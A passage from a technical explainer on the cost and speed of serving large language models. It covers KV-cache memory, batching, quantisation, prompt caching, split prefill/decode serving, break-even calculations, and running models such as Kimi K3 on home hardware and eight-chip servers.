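The KV cache also slows generation, because the processor normally reads a conversation's whole cache for every new token. If the invented model used 70 kilobytes per token, a 100,000-token conversation would add 7 GB to the 16 GB of weights read each time. The speed limit on the 500 GB per second machine would drop from 31 tokens a second to 22. At 516 kilobytes per token, the limit would drop to about 7 tokens a second.

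Erdil estimated the cost of reading the cache for Mistral Large 2, which stores about 360 kilobytes per token of context. With 100,000 tokens of context, the processor reads 36 GB of cache for each token it writes. On an H100 costing $2 an hour, the reading alone costs about $6 per million output tokens. Serving more people at once doesn't lower this cost, since each person has a separate cache to read.

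Developers have responded by changing the models. vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used open-source program for serving models, describes newer designs in which some layers keep only a recent stretch of the conversation or a running summary of it. These layers use much less memory, but the serving software has to manage several kinds of cache at once.

### Batching, and why all the weights stay in memory

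Once the processor has fetched a weight for one user, it can use it for others at almost no extra cost. Modern servers do this with continuous batching. After each round of tokens, the software removes finished requests and adds new ones, so nobody waits for the longest answer in the group.

In a model that uses every weight for every token, the cost per token falls almost in proportion to the number of users, until arithmetic takes as long as reading memory. Erdil gives the batch size at which that happens:

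best batch size = bytes per parameter × peak FLOP per second ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second and reads 3.3 terabytes per second from memory, so the cost per token stops falling at a batch of about 300 requests. Larger batches make each user wait longer.

Batching works less well at first for mixture-of-experts models, because different users' tokens need different experts. Suppose each token picks its experts at random, independently of the others. If a model uses one expert in every *s* for each token, then with *b* users

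share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/*s*)ᵇ

The next table applies Erdil's formula to the invented model, treating all its weights as expert weights. It shows the speed limits set by reading weights on a 500 GB per second machine and on a server with eight B200s. It leaves out the KV cache and the delays between chips, so real speeds are lower, especially in the fastest cases.

| Users at once | Weights read per round | Home machine: each user | Home machine: total | Server: each user | Server: total |
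|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 GB (3%) | 31 tokens/s | 31 tokens/s | 4,000 tokens/s | 4,000 tokens/s |
| 10 | 139 GB (28%) | 3.6 | 36 | 460 | 4,600 |
| 100 | 481 GB (96%) | 1.0 | 104 | 133 | 13,300 |

The home machine generates only slightly more tokens per second for ten people than for one, so each of the ten waits nearly nine times as long per token. The server can give 100 people a comfortable speed because it reads the whole model in less than a hundredth of a second.

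The server needs all 500 GB in fast memory even for a single user, because the next token may need different experts, as with Kimi K3. Fetching 16 GB of missing experts from a disk that reads 10 GB per second would take 1.6 seconds per token. With 100 users, the server needs almost every expert in every round.

Hosts have to trade off interactivity, the speed at which each user receives tokens, against throughput, the total number of tokens the server produces per second. In one test by Shan and colleagues, raising interactivity from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second per chip. Each user's tokens arrived about ten times as fast but cost about 30 times as much to produce. This is why some companies charge extra for a "fast mode" of the same model.

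### Fewer bits per weight, and guessing ahead

Quantisation reduces both the memory a model needs and the data the processor reads for each token. For the invented model on the 500 GB per second machine, the effect is proportional.

| Bits per weight | Weight memory | Read per token | Speed limit for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 64 GB | 8 tokens/s |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 32 GB | 16 tokens/s |
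| 4 | 500 GB | 16 GB | 31 tokens/s |

The speed gains on a server are smaller, because delays between chips don't shrink with the weights. Erdil found that halving the bits per weight makes tokens arrive only about 20% faster, unless it lets the model fit on one chip or in one server. But it saves a lot of money. In his cost model, Llama 3 70B costs $0.70 per million tokens at 16 bits, $0.37 at 8 bits and $0.23 at 4 bits, and the number of H100s in the cheapest sensible setup falls from 13 to 7 to 4.

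The saving from going from 16 to 8 bits depends on the model and the chip. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, found that the change raised maximum throughput on H100s by 31% for an ordinary model and by 69% and 74% for two mixture-of-experts models. On the older A100, which has no circuits for this kind of 8-bit arithmetic, the same change made the ordinary model 17% more expensive to run.

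Quantisation rounds the weights, and too much rounding makes a model's answers worse. Hosts have to test for this on their own tasks, because neither Erdil's calculations nor Patil's throughput tests measure quality. Rounding the weights does not shrink the KV cache, which hosts can round separately.

Another method, speculative decoding, speeds up generation without changing the model's answers. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, which takes about as long as writing one token. If the large model accepts 80% of guesses and the small model makes five at a time, each pass produces an average of 3.4 tokens. Running the small model offsets some of the gain. Erdil calculated that Llama 3.1 405B could serve each user about twice as fast this way for a similar cost per token.

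### Prompt caching

A model has no memory between requests, so each time a user adds a message, the application sends the whole conversation again. Without caching, the server has to process all of it each time. If a session has 40 turns and each adds 3,000 tokens, the server processes 2.46 million tokens in total, although the conversation is only 120,000 tokens long.

Prompt caching avoids this by keeping the KV cache after each answer. When the next request begins with the same text, the server loads the saved cache and processes only the new part. In the 40-turn session, this cuts the input processing to about a twentieth. The beginning has to match exactly, because the numbers saved for each token depend on all the tokens before it.

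Caching matters most for AI agents, which send their growing history to the model at each of the many small steps in a task. vLLM reports that in a public benchmark made from real programming sessions, the median request had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, and the server could take more than 96% of the input from the cache. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* explains that the cost of serving agents therefore depends mostly on how much cache the host can store and how often requests can reuse it.

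Companies' prices reflect this. vLLM lists Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5 as $5 per million new input tokens, $0.50 per million cached input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A request with the median lengths above would cost about 11 cents with 96% of its input cached and 72 cents with none. The 444 output tokens account for about one cent in either case.

At 70 kilobytes per token, the cache for a 142,000-token session takes up about 10 GB, and an agent may leave it unused for minutes while a program runs or a person reads the result. vLLM can move idle caches to the server's ordinary memory or to disks and share them among machines. Loading 10 GB over a link that carries 50 GB per second takes a fifth of a second, whereas processing the text again to rebuild the cache would keep eight H100s busy for more than two seconds.

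These savings only matter when the server has other requests to process in the time saved. Patil tested prompts that shared 200 of their 512 tokens. Caching made no difference to the cost per token when requests arrived slowly, but cut it by 20% to 22% when the server was full.

### Separate machines for reading and writing

Reading prompts and generating answers slow each other down when they share a machine. A long prompt can occupy the processors for seconds, freezing other users' half-finished answers. One solution is to split long prompts into pieces and process one piece between rounds of generation, though the person who sent the long prompt then waits longer for the answer to begin. In vLLM's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300s, limiting each prompt to 512 tokens per round raised throughput by up to 93% and more than doubled interactivity.

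Larger hosts often have one group of servers read prompts and send the finished KV caches over the network to another group, which generates the answers. This lets the host set up each group for its own job. According to *InfiniLoRA* (2026), one request is enough to keep a prompt-reading chip busy, but a generating chip needs tens to hundreds of requests at once to make full use of its memory.

The host also has to balance the machines that read prompts against those that generate answers. According to *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026), if the prompt readers are too fast, caches pile up waiting for the generating machines, and if they are too slow, the generating machines sit idle. The right balance depends on how long prompts and answers are. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), each eight-chip server read 52,300 tokens a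 second or wrote 22,300, with 2,000-token prompts. At those speeds, a reading server handles about 26 requests a second. If answers average 500 tokens, a generating server finishes about 45 requests a second, so the host needs nearly two reading servers for each generating one. If answers average 2,000 tokens, it needs more than two generating servers for each reading one.

Split serving is now standard among large hosts. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) reports that all major serving programs support it and that DeepSeek and Google's Gemini use it, and SemiAnalysis says that frontier laboratories run it in production. The basic form has a drawback in long conversations. The generating machine holds the cache for the model's latest answer, where the reading machine can't access it, so each new message goes through both groups of machines again. Hosts can avoid this by sharing caches among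 all their machines or by letting the generating machines read short additions.

Small hosts gain much less from splitting the work. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) warns that it can be counterproductive with only one or a few servers, especially for smaller models. There may not be enough requests to keep both groups busy, and sending the caches takes time. Over a 50 GB per second link, sending the cache for a 100,000-token conversation takes about 0.14 seconds if the model uses 70 kilobytes per token, and about one second if it uses 516 kilobytes.

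### The cost of a token

Because a server's hourly cost is nearly fixed, the cost of a token depends on how many tokens the server produces in that hour.

cost per million tokens = hourly cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)

Suppose a server costs $40 an hour, including everything.

| Use | Tokens per second | Tokens per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user | 40 | 144,000 | $278 |
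| Full batches | 4,000 | 14.4 million | $2.80 |
| Full batches, 10% utilisation | 400 on average | 1.44 million | $28 |

Utilisation here means the number of tokens a server actually produces divided by the number it could produce running full batches. The real cost per token is the cost at full load divided by utilisation, so tokens cost ten times as much at 10% utilisation as at full load.

Patil measured this effect by sending requests to the same hardware at different rates, each with 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens. For a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on one H100 at $6.98 an hour, a million output tokens cost $7.60 at one request a second, $0.79 at ten and $0.32 at fifty. Across all the models on H100s, the cost at one request a second was 17 to 36 times the cost at full load. Patil also looked at more than 15 public cost calculators and found that they either require users to guess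 utilisation or assume it is 100%, which can make hosting look far cheaper than it will be.

Even a host with plenty of customers can't run at full load if it promises quick answers. At the cheapest settings in Patil's tests, the slowest 1% of requests took more than two seconds to begin returning an answer, and in some cases more than 15. Patil also tested a stricter standard, which required 99% of requests to start within 0.3 seconds and continue at no more than 0.05 seconds per token. Meeting it raised the cost by 13% to 91%, depending on the model.

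Published costs can also differ greatly because they count different tokens. Patil divides the hourly cost by output tokens only. SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3* divides it by input and output tokens together and gets $0.08 per million for agents on Nvidia's GB300 racks. If every request had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, the same cost would be about $26 per million output tokens, so comparing the $0.08 with a company's price for output tokens would be very misleading.

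### When owning hardware is cheaper than paying per token

A customer who pays for each token has a bill that rises with use, while an owner's costs are nearly fixed. The owner's monthly cost is the purchase price divided by the months the hardware will be useful, plus staff, space and the electricity the server uses when idle. Busy servers use more electricity, which adds a small cost per token. The two options cost the same when

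fixed monthly cost + volume × extra cost per token = volume × price per token

Rearranging this gives the break-even volume:

break-even volume = fixed monthly cost ÷ (price per token − extra cost per token)

At $40 an hour, the server costs $29,200 for a 730-hour month. At 4,000 tokens a second, it can produce at most 10.5 billion tokens in that time. If the $40 already covers electricity, each extra token adds no cost.

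| Price from another host, per million tokens | Break-even volume per month | Utilisation required |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 1.2 billion | 11% |
| $10 | 2.9 billion | 28% |
| $3 | 9.7 billion | 93% |
| $2 | 14.6 billion | Impossible |

These volumes are large for human users. Someone who receives 10,000 tokens of answers on each of 21 working days uses 210,000 a month, so it would take about 14,000 such people to reach 2.9 billion. Agents reach that volume much sooner, and their use is easier to count in requests. The typical agent request above costs 11 cents at Opus 5's prices, so a server that costs $40 an hour breaks even at about 370 requests an hour, or one every ten seconds. This assumes that the server can handle that many requests and that its model does the work as well as Opus 5.

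An owner can also ask how long the hardware takes to pay for itself:

months to break even = hardware price ÷ (monthly bill avoided − monthly electricity)

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, used this formula to compare nine open-weight models with commercial services. Small models on a $2,000 graphics card paid for themselves within about three months. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, on four A100 chips costing $60,000, took 34 months to break even against GPT-5 and 4.3 months against the much more expensive Claude 4 Opus.

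Their estimates assume the hardware runs at full capacity for an eight-hour working day, and they leave out staff. If the Qwen server were only half busy, it would take about 70 months to break even instead of 34, by which time the chips would be badly out of date. Pan and colleagues also assume two output tokens for every input token, although they describe the usual ratio as the reverse. Reversing the ratio at the same server speed would lengthen the 34 months to about 59. The low figures for small models are more reliable, because a $2,000 purchase is easy to recover even with light use.

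A buyer can often get the same open-weight model from a commercial host, and which option is cheaper depends on how busy each keeps its hardware. Suppose the commercial host has the same servers at the same cost, keeps them 60% busy and adds a 50% markup. Owning is then cheaper only if the buyer's server is more than 40% busy. A server used only during a 40-hour working week is at most 24% busy, so to make owning cheaper, the buyer would also have to run other work at night, such as processing documents in bulk.

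## Running models at home

A home computer sits idle most of the day, so its owner rarely gets the low cost per token of a busy server. People still run models at home because their text never leaves the house and because a small model works well on a graphics card they may already own for games.

### What fits on one graphics card

Nvidia's fastest consumer card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory and can read up to 1.8 terabytes from it each second (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026, *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*). A model with 27 billion parameters, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, takes about 14 GB at four bits per weight, which leaves plenty of memory for the conversation. The bandwidth formula puts its limit for one user at about 130 tokens a second, compared with about 115 for Google's Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters. One owner reports more than 100 tokens a second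 from Gemma 4 with speculative decoding, and 880 in total when the card works through many requests together. These figures are anecdotal, but they are possible on this hardware.

Cheaper cards with 16 GB can run out of memory even when the model file fits, because each conversation also needs its own KV cache. Knoop and Holtmann ran OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on a 16 GB card with short prompts, but Google's smaller Gemma 3 12B ran out of memory when several users sent 8,000-token prompts at once.

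Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 at a list price of $1,999. By early September 2026 the average price was close to $5,000, up 41% since February, according to TechSpot. Windows Central (2026) attributes the increase to a shortage of memory chips, which led Nvidia in July to raise its prices for card makers. It also found a complete HP desktop with an RTX 5090 for $4,389.99, less than the card alone.

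### How far home-sized models trail the frontier

In 2025 Epoch AI found that models running on one top gaming card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. *How far behind are open models?* also found that open models in general lag further on private tests than on public ones.

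Mozilla's September 2026 comparison is newer but gives the gap in points, not months. The best open model that runs on a single graphics card trailed the leader by more than twice as many points as the best one that runs on a whole server. The strongest open models of any size are about four months behind, so the best model for one gaming card is probably closer to a year behind, and further behind on work unlike the public tests.

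### Consumer cards in a small business

In a study published in January 2026, Knoop and Holtmann examined whether small companies could replace commercial services with consumer graphics cards. They rented three cards from Nvidia's Blackwell generation and tested Qwen3-8B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and GPT-OSS-20B in 79 combinations of hardware, precision and prompt length. The tests imitated short chat messages, questions about long documents, and requests to three specialised versions of one model.

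The table gives results for Qwen3-8B with 4-bit weights. The chat test sent 128 requests at once. The document test sent eight requests at once, each with an 8,000-token prompt. The speeds are totals for all users.

| Card | List price | Chat: tokens/s | Chat: wait for first token | Documents: tokens/s | Documents: wait for first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti | $500 | 2,114 | 0.6 s | 115 | 9.7 s |
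| RTX 5070 Ti | $900 | 3,554 | 0.4 s | 211 | 5.2 s |
| RTX 5090 | $2,000 | 6,894 | 0.2 s | 411 | 0.5 s |

The cheapest card gives the most chat per dollar, but the RTX 5090 is the only single card that answers questions about documents without a long pause. Larger models slow even that card. When four people sent 8,000-token prompts, Gemma 3 27B took 5.7 seconds to begin answering, and with 32,000-token prompts it took 50 seconds. A second card mainly shortens the wait before an answer begins. Two RTX 5070 Ti cards began answering document questions in 0.9 seconds.

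Compressing the weights from 16 bits to 4 lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by about two percentage points on each of three standard tests, and Gemma 3 12B's score on a test of general knowledge by about four. The compressed Qwen3-8B ran 1.6 times as fast and used 41% less energy per token.

At $0.12 per kilowatt-hour (kWh), electricity cost $0.001 to $0.005 per million output tokens for chat, $0.03 to $0.04 for 8,000-token documents and as much as $0.22 for 32,000-token ones. Knoop and Holtmann conclude that running a model locally is 40 to 200 times cheaper than the cheapest commercial services, but that comparison leaves out the cost of hardware. With the card included, they put the cost at $0.02 to $0.09 per million tokens, about 3 to 11 times cheaper than the $0.23 they calculated for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. They also measured only the cards' electricity use, and the rest of the computer adds 20%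 to 40%.

### Why the payback time runs from days to decades

Knoop and Holtmann calculate that an RTX 5090 that handles 30 million tokens a day saves $6.84 a day compared with GPT-5 nano and pays for itself in 292 days. At 1 million tokens a day, it saves 23 cents a day and takes 24 years to pay for itself. The next table extends the calculation to the card's 2026 price.

| Card price and daily use | Against GPT-5 nano ($0.23 per million) | Against GPT-5 mini ($1.13) | Against Claude Opus 4.5 ($15) |
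|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000, 30 million tokens | 292 days | 59 days | 4 days |
| $2,000, 1 million tokens | 8,772 days | about 1,770 days | 133 days |
| $5,000, 30 million tokens | about 730 days | about 150 days | 11 days |
| $5,000, 1 million tokens | about 21,900 days | about 4,430 days | 333 days |

No model in the study could do the same work as Opus 4.5, so the column for Opus 4.5 compares very different products. Knoop and Holtmann treat the cheap services as the fair match for models of this size. At the 2026 price, the card takes about two years to pay for itself against GPT-5 nano even at heavy use, which is the full working life they assume for it.

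The paper describes 30 million tokens a day as moderate use by a small team. Half of those tokens are output in its calculation, so each person on a team of 20 would have to receive 750,000 tokens of answers a day. A team would reach that volume only with agents or bulk processing.

At 1 million tokens a day, even the 23 cents may be too low. A desktop that draws 60 watts when idle uses 1.4 kWh a day, which costs 17 cents at the study's rate. Someone who would have the computer on anyway can ignore that cost, and also most of the purchase price if they bought the card for games.

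### Desktops with shared memory

In some desktop computers, the processor and the graphics chip share one large pool of memory. This shared memory is slower than a graphics card's but holds much larger models. Nvidia's DGX Spark has 128 GB of it. vLLM (2026) describes the machine as a bridge between developing on a laptop and serving from a data center, and has demonstrated it with a 4-bit version of Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super. One commenter estimated that 16 of them with a network switch would cost a little over $100,000, or around $6,000 per machine.

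Mixture-of-experts models suit these machines well. In August 2026, an owner ran Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion total parameters and 18 billion active ones, on two linked Sparks. The results are in *GLM-5.3-Flash running on 2x DGX Spark (sm_121) day-0*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum. The pair generated 14.6 tokens a second without speculative decoding. With it, they reached 20 for ordinary prose, 25 for code and 30 for highly structured text. The gain is larger for more predictable text, which is easier to guess. These speeds are comfortable for one reader, and the model is ten times as large as those that fit on an RTX 5090.

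### How big Kimi K3 is

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is the extreme case. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the file listing on Hugging Face. Some websites give 1.42 terabytes because they use binary units, in which a terabyte is about 10% larger. The weights would take up only 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, but only the experts use four bits per weight, while the rest of the network uses 16.

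Moonshot AI trained the model with 4-bit weights from the start of fine-tuning, so the download is the full-quality version. Of the model's 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the KV cache grows with the conversation in only the other 24. This makes the model's limit of about a million tokens more practical when the weights nearly fill the machine's memory.

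Kimi K3 is also harder to use on slow hardware because it always reasons before it answers, at maximum effort unless the user chooses a lower setting, and because the application has to send that reasoning back with each new message. At 4 tokens a second, 5,000 tokens of reasoning take 21 minutes before the answer begins.

### Squeezing the weights further

Few home computers have 1.56 terabytes of memory, so hobbyists use compressed versions that store the model's weights in fewer bits. Unsloth (2026), a company that makes them, compared its versions with the original on perplexity and agreement. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a sample of text, so lower is better. Agreement is the share of positions where the compressed model and the original predict the same token as most likely to come next.

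| Version | Size | Perplexity | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest 1-bit tested | 594 GB | 2.58 | 79% |
| Smallest 2-bit | 711 GB | 2.13 | 84% |
| Larger 2-bit | 861 GB | 1.74 | 90% |
| Original | 1,560 GB | 1.46 | 100% |

The agreement figure, which Unsloth calls "accuracy", measures how often a compressed version prefers the same token as the original, not how often its answers are right. The 1-bit version prefers a different token about once in every five. Many of these will be harmless synonyms, but one wrong token can break a long chain of reasoning or a computer program. Unsloth finds the 1-bit version "surprisingly usable". Featherless, a hosting company, considers the 861 GB version the smallest worth running, and argues that the 1-bit files are so degraded on code and tool use that the original's test scores no longer apply to them. Unsloth wants people to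 download its files and Featherless wants them to pay for hosting, and neither published scores on real tasks.

File size is a poor guide to quality. Unsloth measured a perplexity of 54.56 for another maker's 1-bit file, about 21 times worse than its own slightly smaller file.

Even these files are too big for most desktops. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, a separate set that starts at about 540 GB, recommends servers rather than desktops. Featherless lists a 466 GB file, which would fit in a machine with 512 GB, but calls it the least faithful.

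### Running Kimi K3 from server memory

Ordinary server memory is slower than a graphics card's memory, but a single machine can hold far more of it. Featherless calculates that a server with 576 GB per second of memory bandwidth could generate at most 11 tokens a second, because the processor must read 52 GB of active weights for each token.

The 52 GB figure is based on storing every active weight in 4 bits. Unsloth saved 50 GB by storing some of the non-expert weights in 8 bits instead of 16, which implies that at least 50 billion parameters lie outside the experts. Nearly all of them are used for every token. Reading those 50 billion at 16 bits and the other 54 billion active weights at 4 bits would take about 127 GB per token, which would lower the limit to about 4.5 tokens a second. An owner can get back to 11 or more by compressing the non-expert weights or keeping them on a graphics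 card.

Owners report speeds well below 11 tokens a second, though all of these reports are anecdotes. Daily News' *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* summarises one user's post. The machine, with 768 GB of system memory and two RTX 5090s, ran a 2-bit version, reading prompts at 50 to 70 tokens a second and generating about 4. The standard benchmark program crashed, and generation sped up as the test went on. System and graphics memory total 832 GB, less than Unsloth's larger 2-bit file, so the computer may have been fetching some weights from disk.

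The same site's *Running the 2.8T Kimi-k3 Model Locally via llama.cpp* reports 0.23 tokens a second on a workstation with 512 GB of memory and two professional graphics cards. In a thread on Kimi K3's Hugging Face page, another user predicted 3 to 6 tokens a second from a recycled server costing under $10,000. That user had not built the machine and assumed about 50 billion active parameters, half the real number.

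### Streaming the weights from disk

A program can also leave the experts on a solid-state disk and fetch only the ones each token needs. SQLite Cloud (2026) published one called WASTE and reported 0.32 to 0.34 tokens a second on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory. A 1,000-token answer takes about 50 minutes at that speed. Reading a 1,000-token prompt takes another 35 minutes at the documented speed of 0.47 tokens a second.

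The program reads about 17 GB of expert weights for each token. The laptop's disk delivers nearly 13 GB per second, so this takes more than a second, which is over half the total time per token. A faster processor would therefore help little. With the weights on an external USB drive, each token took 13 seconds. WASTE also compresses the experts from four bits to three, so the model it runs differs slightly from the one Moonshot released.

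SparkLab takes the same approach on one DGX Spark in *Kimi K3 NVFP4*, and reports that the disk still limits speed and that the model isn't interactive.

### Sixteen linked desktops

The most successful run at home with a published log used 16 DGX Sparks with about 2 terabytes of memory in total. Forum user ciprianveg combined his eight machines with his brother's eight and described the results on Nvidia's developer forum in *Full Kimi K3 running on 16x GB10 cluster*.

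In real programming work, the cluster produced about 15 tokens a second with short prompts and 8 to 9 once the conversation reached 64,000 tokens. The first measurements, of more than 21 tokens a second, were misleading because the model had been repeating itself, and speculative decoding predicts repeated text very easily. The owner concluded that the cluster was too slow for coding agents. Another forum member disagreed, arguing that Kimi K3 can work unsupervised for hours and that quality and context length matter more than speed.

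After more tuning, the owner reported 21 tokens a second on short prompts, 13 with 60,000 tokens of conversation and 11 with 120,000, and called the cluster "usable". With 120,000 tokens to read, the first word took 170 seconds to appear. These are one person's measurements, but he published the software and settings, so other owners can check them. The cluster drew just over 2,000 watts, which two ordinary American household circuits can supply.

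### What Kimi K3 costs at home

At 4 tokens a second, generating a million tokens takes about 69 hours. A machine that draws 800 watts uses about 56 kWh in that time, which costs about $8 at $0.15 per kWh. Anthropic charges $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5, a stronger closed model, so the electricity alone costs about a third as much.

The hardware costs far more. In July 2026, commenters on the recycled-server plan said a new 32 GB server memory module cost $1,000 or more. At that price, 768 GB costs $24,000, and the 1.5 TB needed for the full weights costs about $50,000. One commenter had seen second-hand memory for about half as much. Two RTX 5090s add roughly $10,000. The table leaves out the processor, motherboard and case, and spreads the cost of the rest over three years of nonstop use.

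| | Server memory, 2-bit weights | 16 DGX Sparks, full weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 4 tokens/s | 11 tokens/s, long conversation |
| Time per million tokens | 69 hours | 25 hours |
| Power | 800 watts, assumed | 2,000 watts |
| Electricity per million tokens | $8 | $8 |
| Main hardware | about $34,000 | about $100,000 |
| Hardware per million tokens | about $90 | about $96 |

Using the machine four hours a day instead of around the clock raises the hardware cost per token sixfold, to more than $500 per million tokens.

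### What home hosting gives, and where it fails

Home hosting keeps prompts and answers on the owner's computer, which matters to a doctor with patient notes or a company with confidential contracts. Knoop and Holtmann name data protection rules as a main reason for small companies to consider it. The owner also decides when to change models, can modify the weights if the licence allows it, and can work offline. No supplier can raise the price or cap the number of messages, but the hardware limits output. A machine that generates 4 tokens a second can produce at most about 350,000 a day.

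Long prompts are the most common problem. At 60 tokens a second, a model takes 28 minutes to process a 100,000-token document before it can start answering.

Agents face this delay at every step. For the median agent request that vLLM measured, the server with 2-bit weights would take about a minute and a half to read the 4% of the input that isn't cached and nearly two minutes to write the output. At that rate, 100 steps would take almost six hours, compared with about 80 minutes on the 16 Sparks. Both totals assume that the software caches the conversation as well as a commercial host does, but some software doesn't. WASTE, for example, doesn't reuse a saved prompt at all.

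Several people can share a home machine if the model is small enough. In Knoop and Holtmann's tests, an RTX 5090 running Qwen3-8B handled 64 simultaneous requests with 2,000-token prompts, generating about 28 tokens a second for each and starting to answer in 0.4 seconds. A family or a small office could easily share that card. But Kimi K3 on a home server is already slow for one person, and two people would each wait nearly twice as long.

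## Running a model on an organisation's own server

Companies, universities and government agencies that want to host a large model often start with a server with eight AI chips. Fast links between the chips let them run one model together, almost like a single large processor. Such a server can hold Kimi K3 entirely in fast memory and serve many people at once. Whether it is cheaper than a commercial service that charges per token (usually called an API) depends mostly on how much the organisation uses it.

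### What an eight-chip server can hold

| Eight chips of this type | Total memory | Example of a model that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 640 GB | GLM-5.2, 753 billion parameters |
| Nvidia H200 | About 1,130 GB | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,536 GB | Two copies of GLM-5.2 |
| Nvidia B300 or AMD MI355X | 2,304 GB | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion |

All of these models have 4-bit weights. At that precision, GLM-5.2 takes up about 465 GB, according to *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026), so four B200s are enough for one copy. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide for users of a Bulgarian supercomputer, explains how to run Kimi K2.5 on one eight-chip server.

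Kimi K3 is slightly too big for eight B200s but fits on eight B300s with 743 GB of memory left over, according to Spheron. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight B300s or eight of AMD's MI355X chips as the easiest way to run the model. Busy services use more chips. The cloud company Lambda tested Kimi K3 on 16 chips in two servers, and Hyperstack ran it on 32 older H100s in four servers for $64 an hour. Dugan (2026) explains in *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* that the H100 can store 4-bit weights but has to convert them to longer numbers before doing arithmetic, so 4-bit weights save memory on the H100 without making it faster.

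Dugan estimates that a server running Kimi K3 has about 600 GB of memory left for conversations. A conversation at the model's full length of a million tokens needs about 15 GB, and one of 128,000 tokens needs about 2 GB. The server could hold about 40 of the longest conversations or 300 of the shorter ones. Those are memory limits, and if 300 people asked for answers at the same moment, each would get them slowly.

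### Price, power and staff

DigitalOcean, the cloud company that published Dugan's article, rents out AMD's MI350X for about $4.76 per chip-hour. Eight of them cost $38 an hour, or $27,800 for a 730-hour month. Peng and colleagues found B200s renting for $3.70 to $5.90 per chip-hour in mid-2026, or $30 to $47 an hour for an eight-chip server.

Buying a server can cost less per month than renting if the server stays useful for long enough. At an assumed price of $500,000, a server used for four years costs about $10,400 a month before power, space and staff. The buyer also bears the risk that newer chips will make the server a poor choice after two years.

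Peng and colleagues estimate that four B200s and their share of the server draw about 6 kilowatts under load. Eight would draw about 12 kilowatts and need a proper server room. Electricity for eight would cost roughly $1,800 a month at the study's Taiwanese price of 13.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, including an extra 50% for cooling.

Staff can cost more than power. Peng and colleagues budget $3,125 a month for a Taiwanese engineer and divide it among about 100 developers. An organisation with ten users, or one in a country with higher wages, would pay far more per person. The engineer also affects the cost of each token, because serving software changes quickly and has to be kept up to date. In March 2026, one fix to vLLM raised the peak throughput of Kimi K2.5 on AMD's MI355X by a factor of 7.7, according to SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference*. A fully loaded server without the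 fix would have cost almost eight times as much per token as one with it.

For a small organisation, this work can outweigh the savings. *Create Your Own Work Stack* (2026) describes a start-up that was spending $325 a month on commercial AI. Its local model replaced $88 to $117 of that and cost $10 to $30 a month to run. The start-up saved at most $107 a month, and its engineers built monitoring tools in time they could have spent on commercial work.

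### Kimi K3: renting a server or paying per token

An organisation can run Kimi K3 on its own server or pay Moonshot AI for access to the same model, so the costs can be compared directly. Moonshot AI's price page lists $3 per million input tokens, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output. If a customer paid only for output, $27,800 a month would buy about 1.85 billion tokens, or about 700 a second around the clock. Dugan estimates that a heavy user needs about 50 million tokens a month, which would cost at most $750, so it would take about 37 such users to justify the server.

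Most customers also pay for input, which lowers the break-even point. The next table shows how many requests per hour would cost $38 at Moonshot's prices. The agent request is the typical one vLLM measured, with 96% of its 142,000 input tokens cached. The other rows are illustrations.

| Type of request | New input | Cached input | Output | API cost | Requests per hour to reach $38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
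| Output only | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.5 cents | 2,540 |
| Short chat message | 2,000 | 0 | 500 | 1.4 cents | 2,820 |
| Question about a long document | 50,000 | 0 | 500 | 15.8 cents | 240 |
| Step by a coding agent | 5,680 | 136,320 | 444 | 6.5 cents | 590 |

The coding agents reach $38 an hour while writing only about 73 tokens a second, a tenth of the output-only figure. If each agent sends a request every 30 seconds, reaching $38 an hour takes five agents working around the clock, or about 21 working a 40-hour week. Without caching, each request would cost 43 cents, and fewer than 90 an hour would reach $38.

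The server also has to keep up with that many requests. At the break-even point, the agents' requests total about 23,300 tokens a second, including cached input. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* and *Running Kimi K3 on B300* measured throughput of input and output tokens combined on agents' programming work in August 2026. The table multiplies their per-chip results by eight and prices the tokens at the API rate for the typical agent request, about $0.45 per million.

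| Server | Speed for each user | Total tokens per second | API price of an hour's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight MI355X | 30 tokens/s | 21,200 | $35 |
| Eight MI355X | 50 tokens/s | 13,000 | $21 |
| Eight B300 | 50 tokens/s | 48,700 | $79 |
| Eight B300 | 100 tokens/s | 32,400 | $53 |

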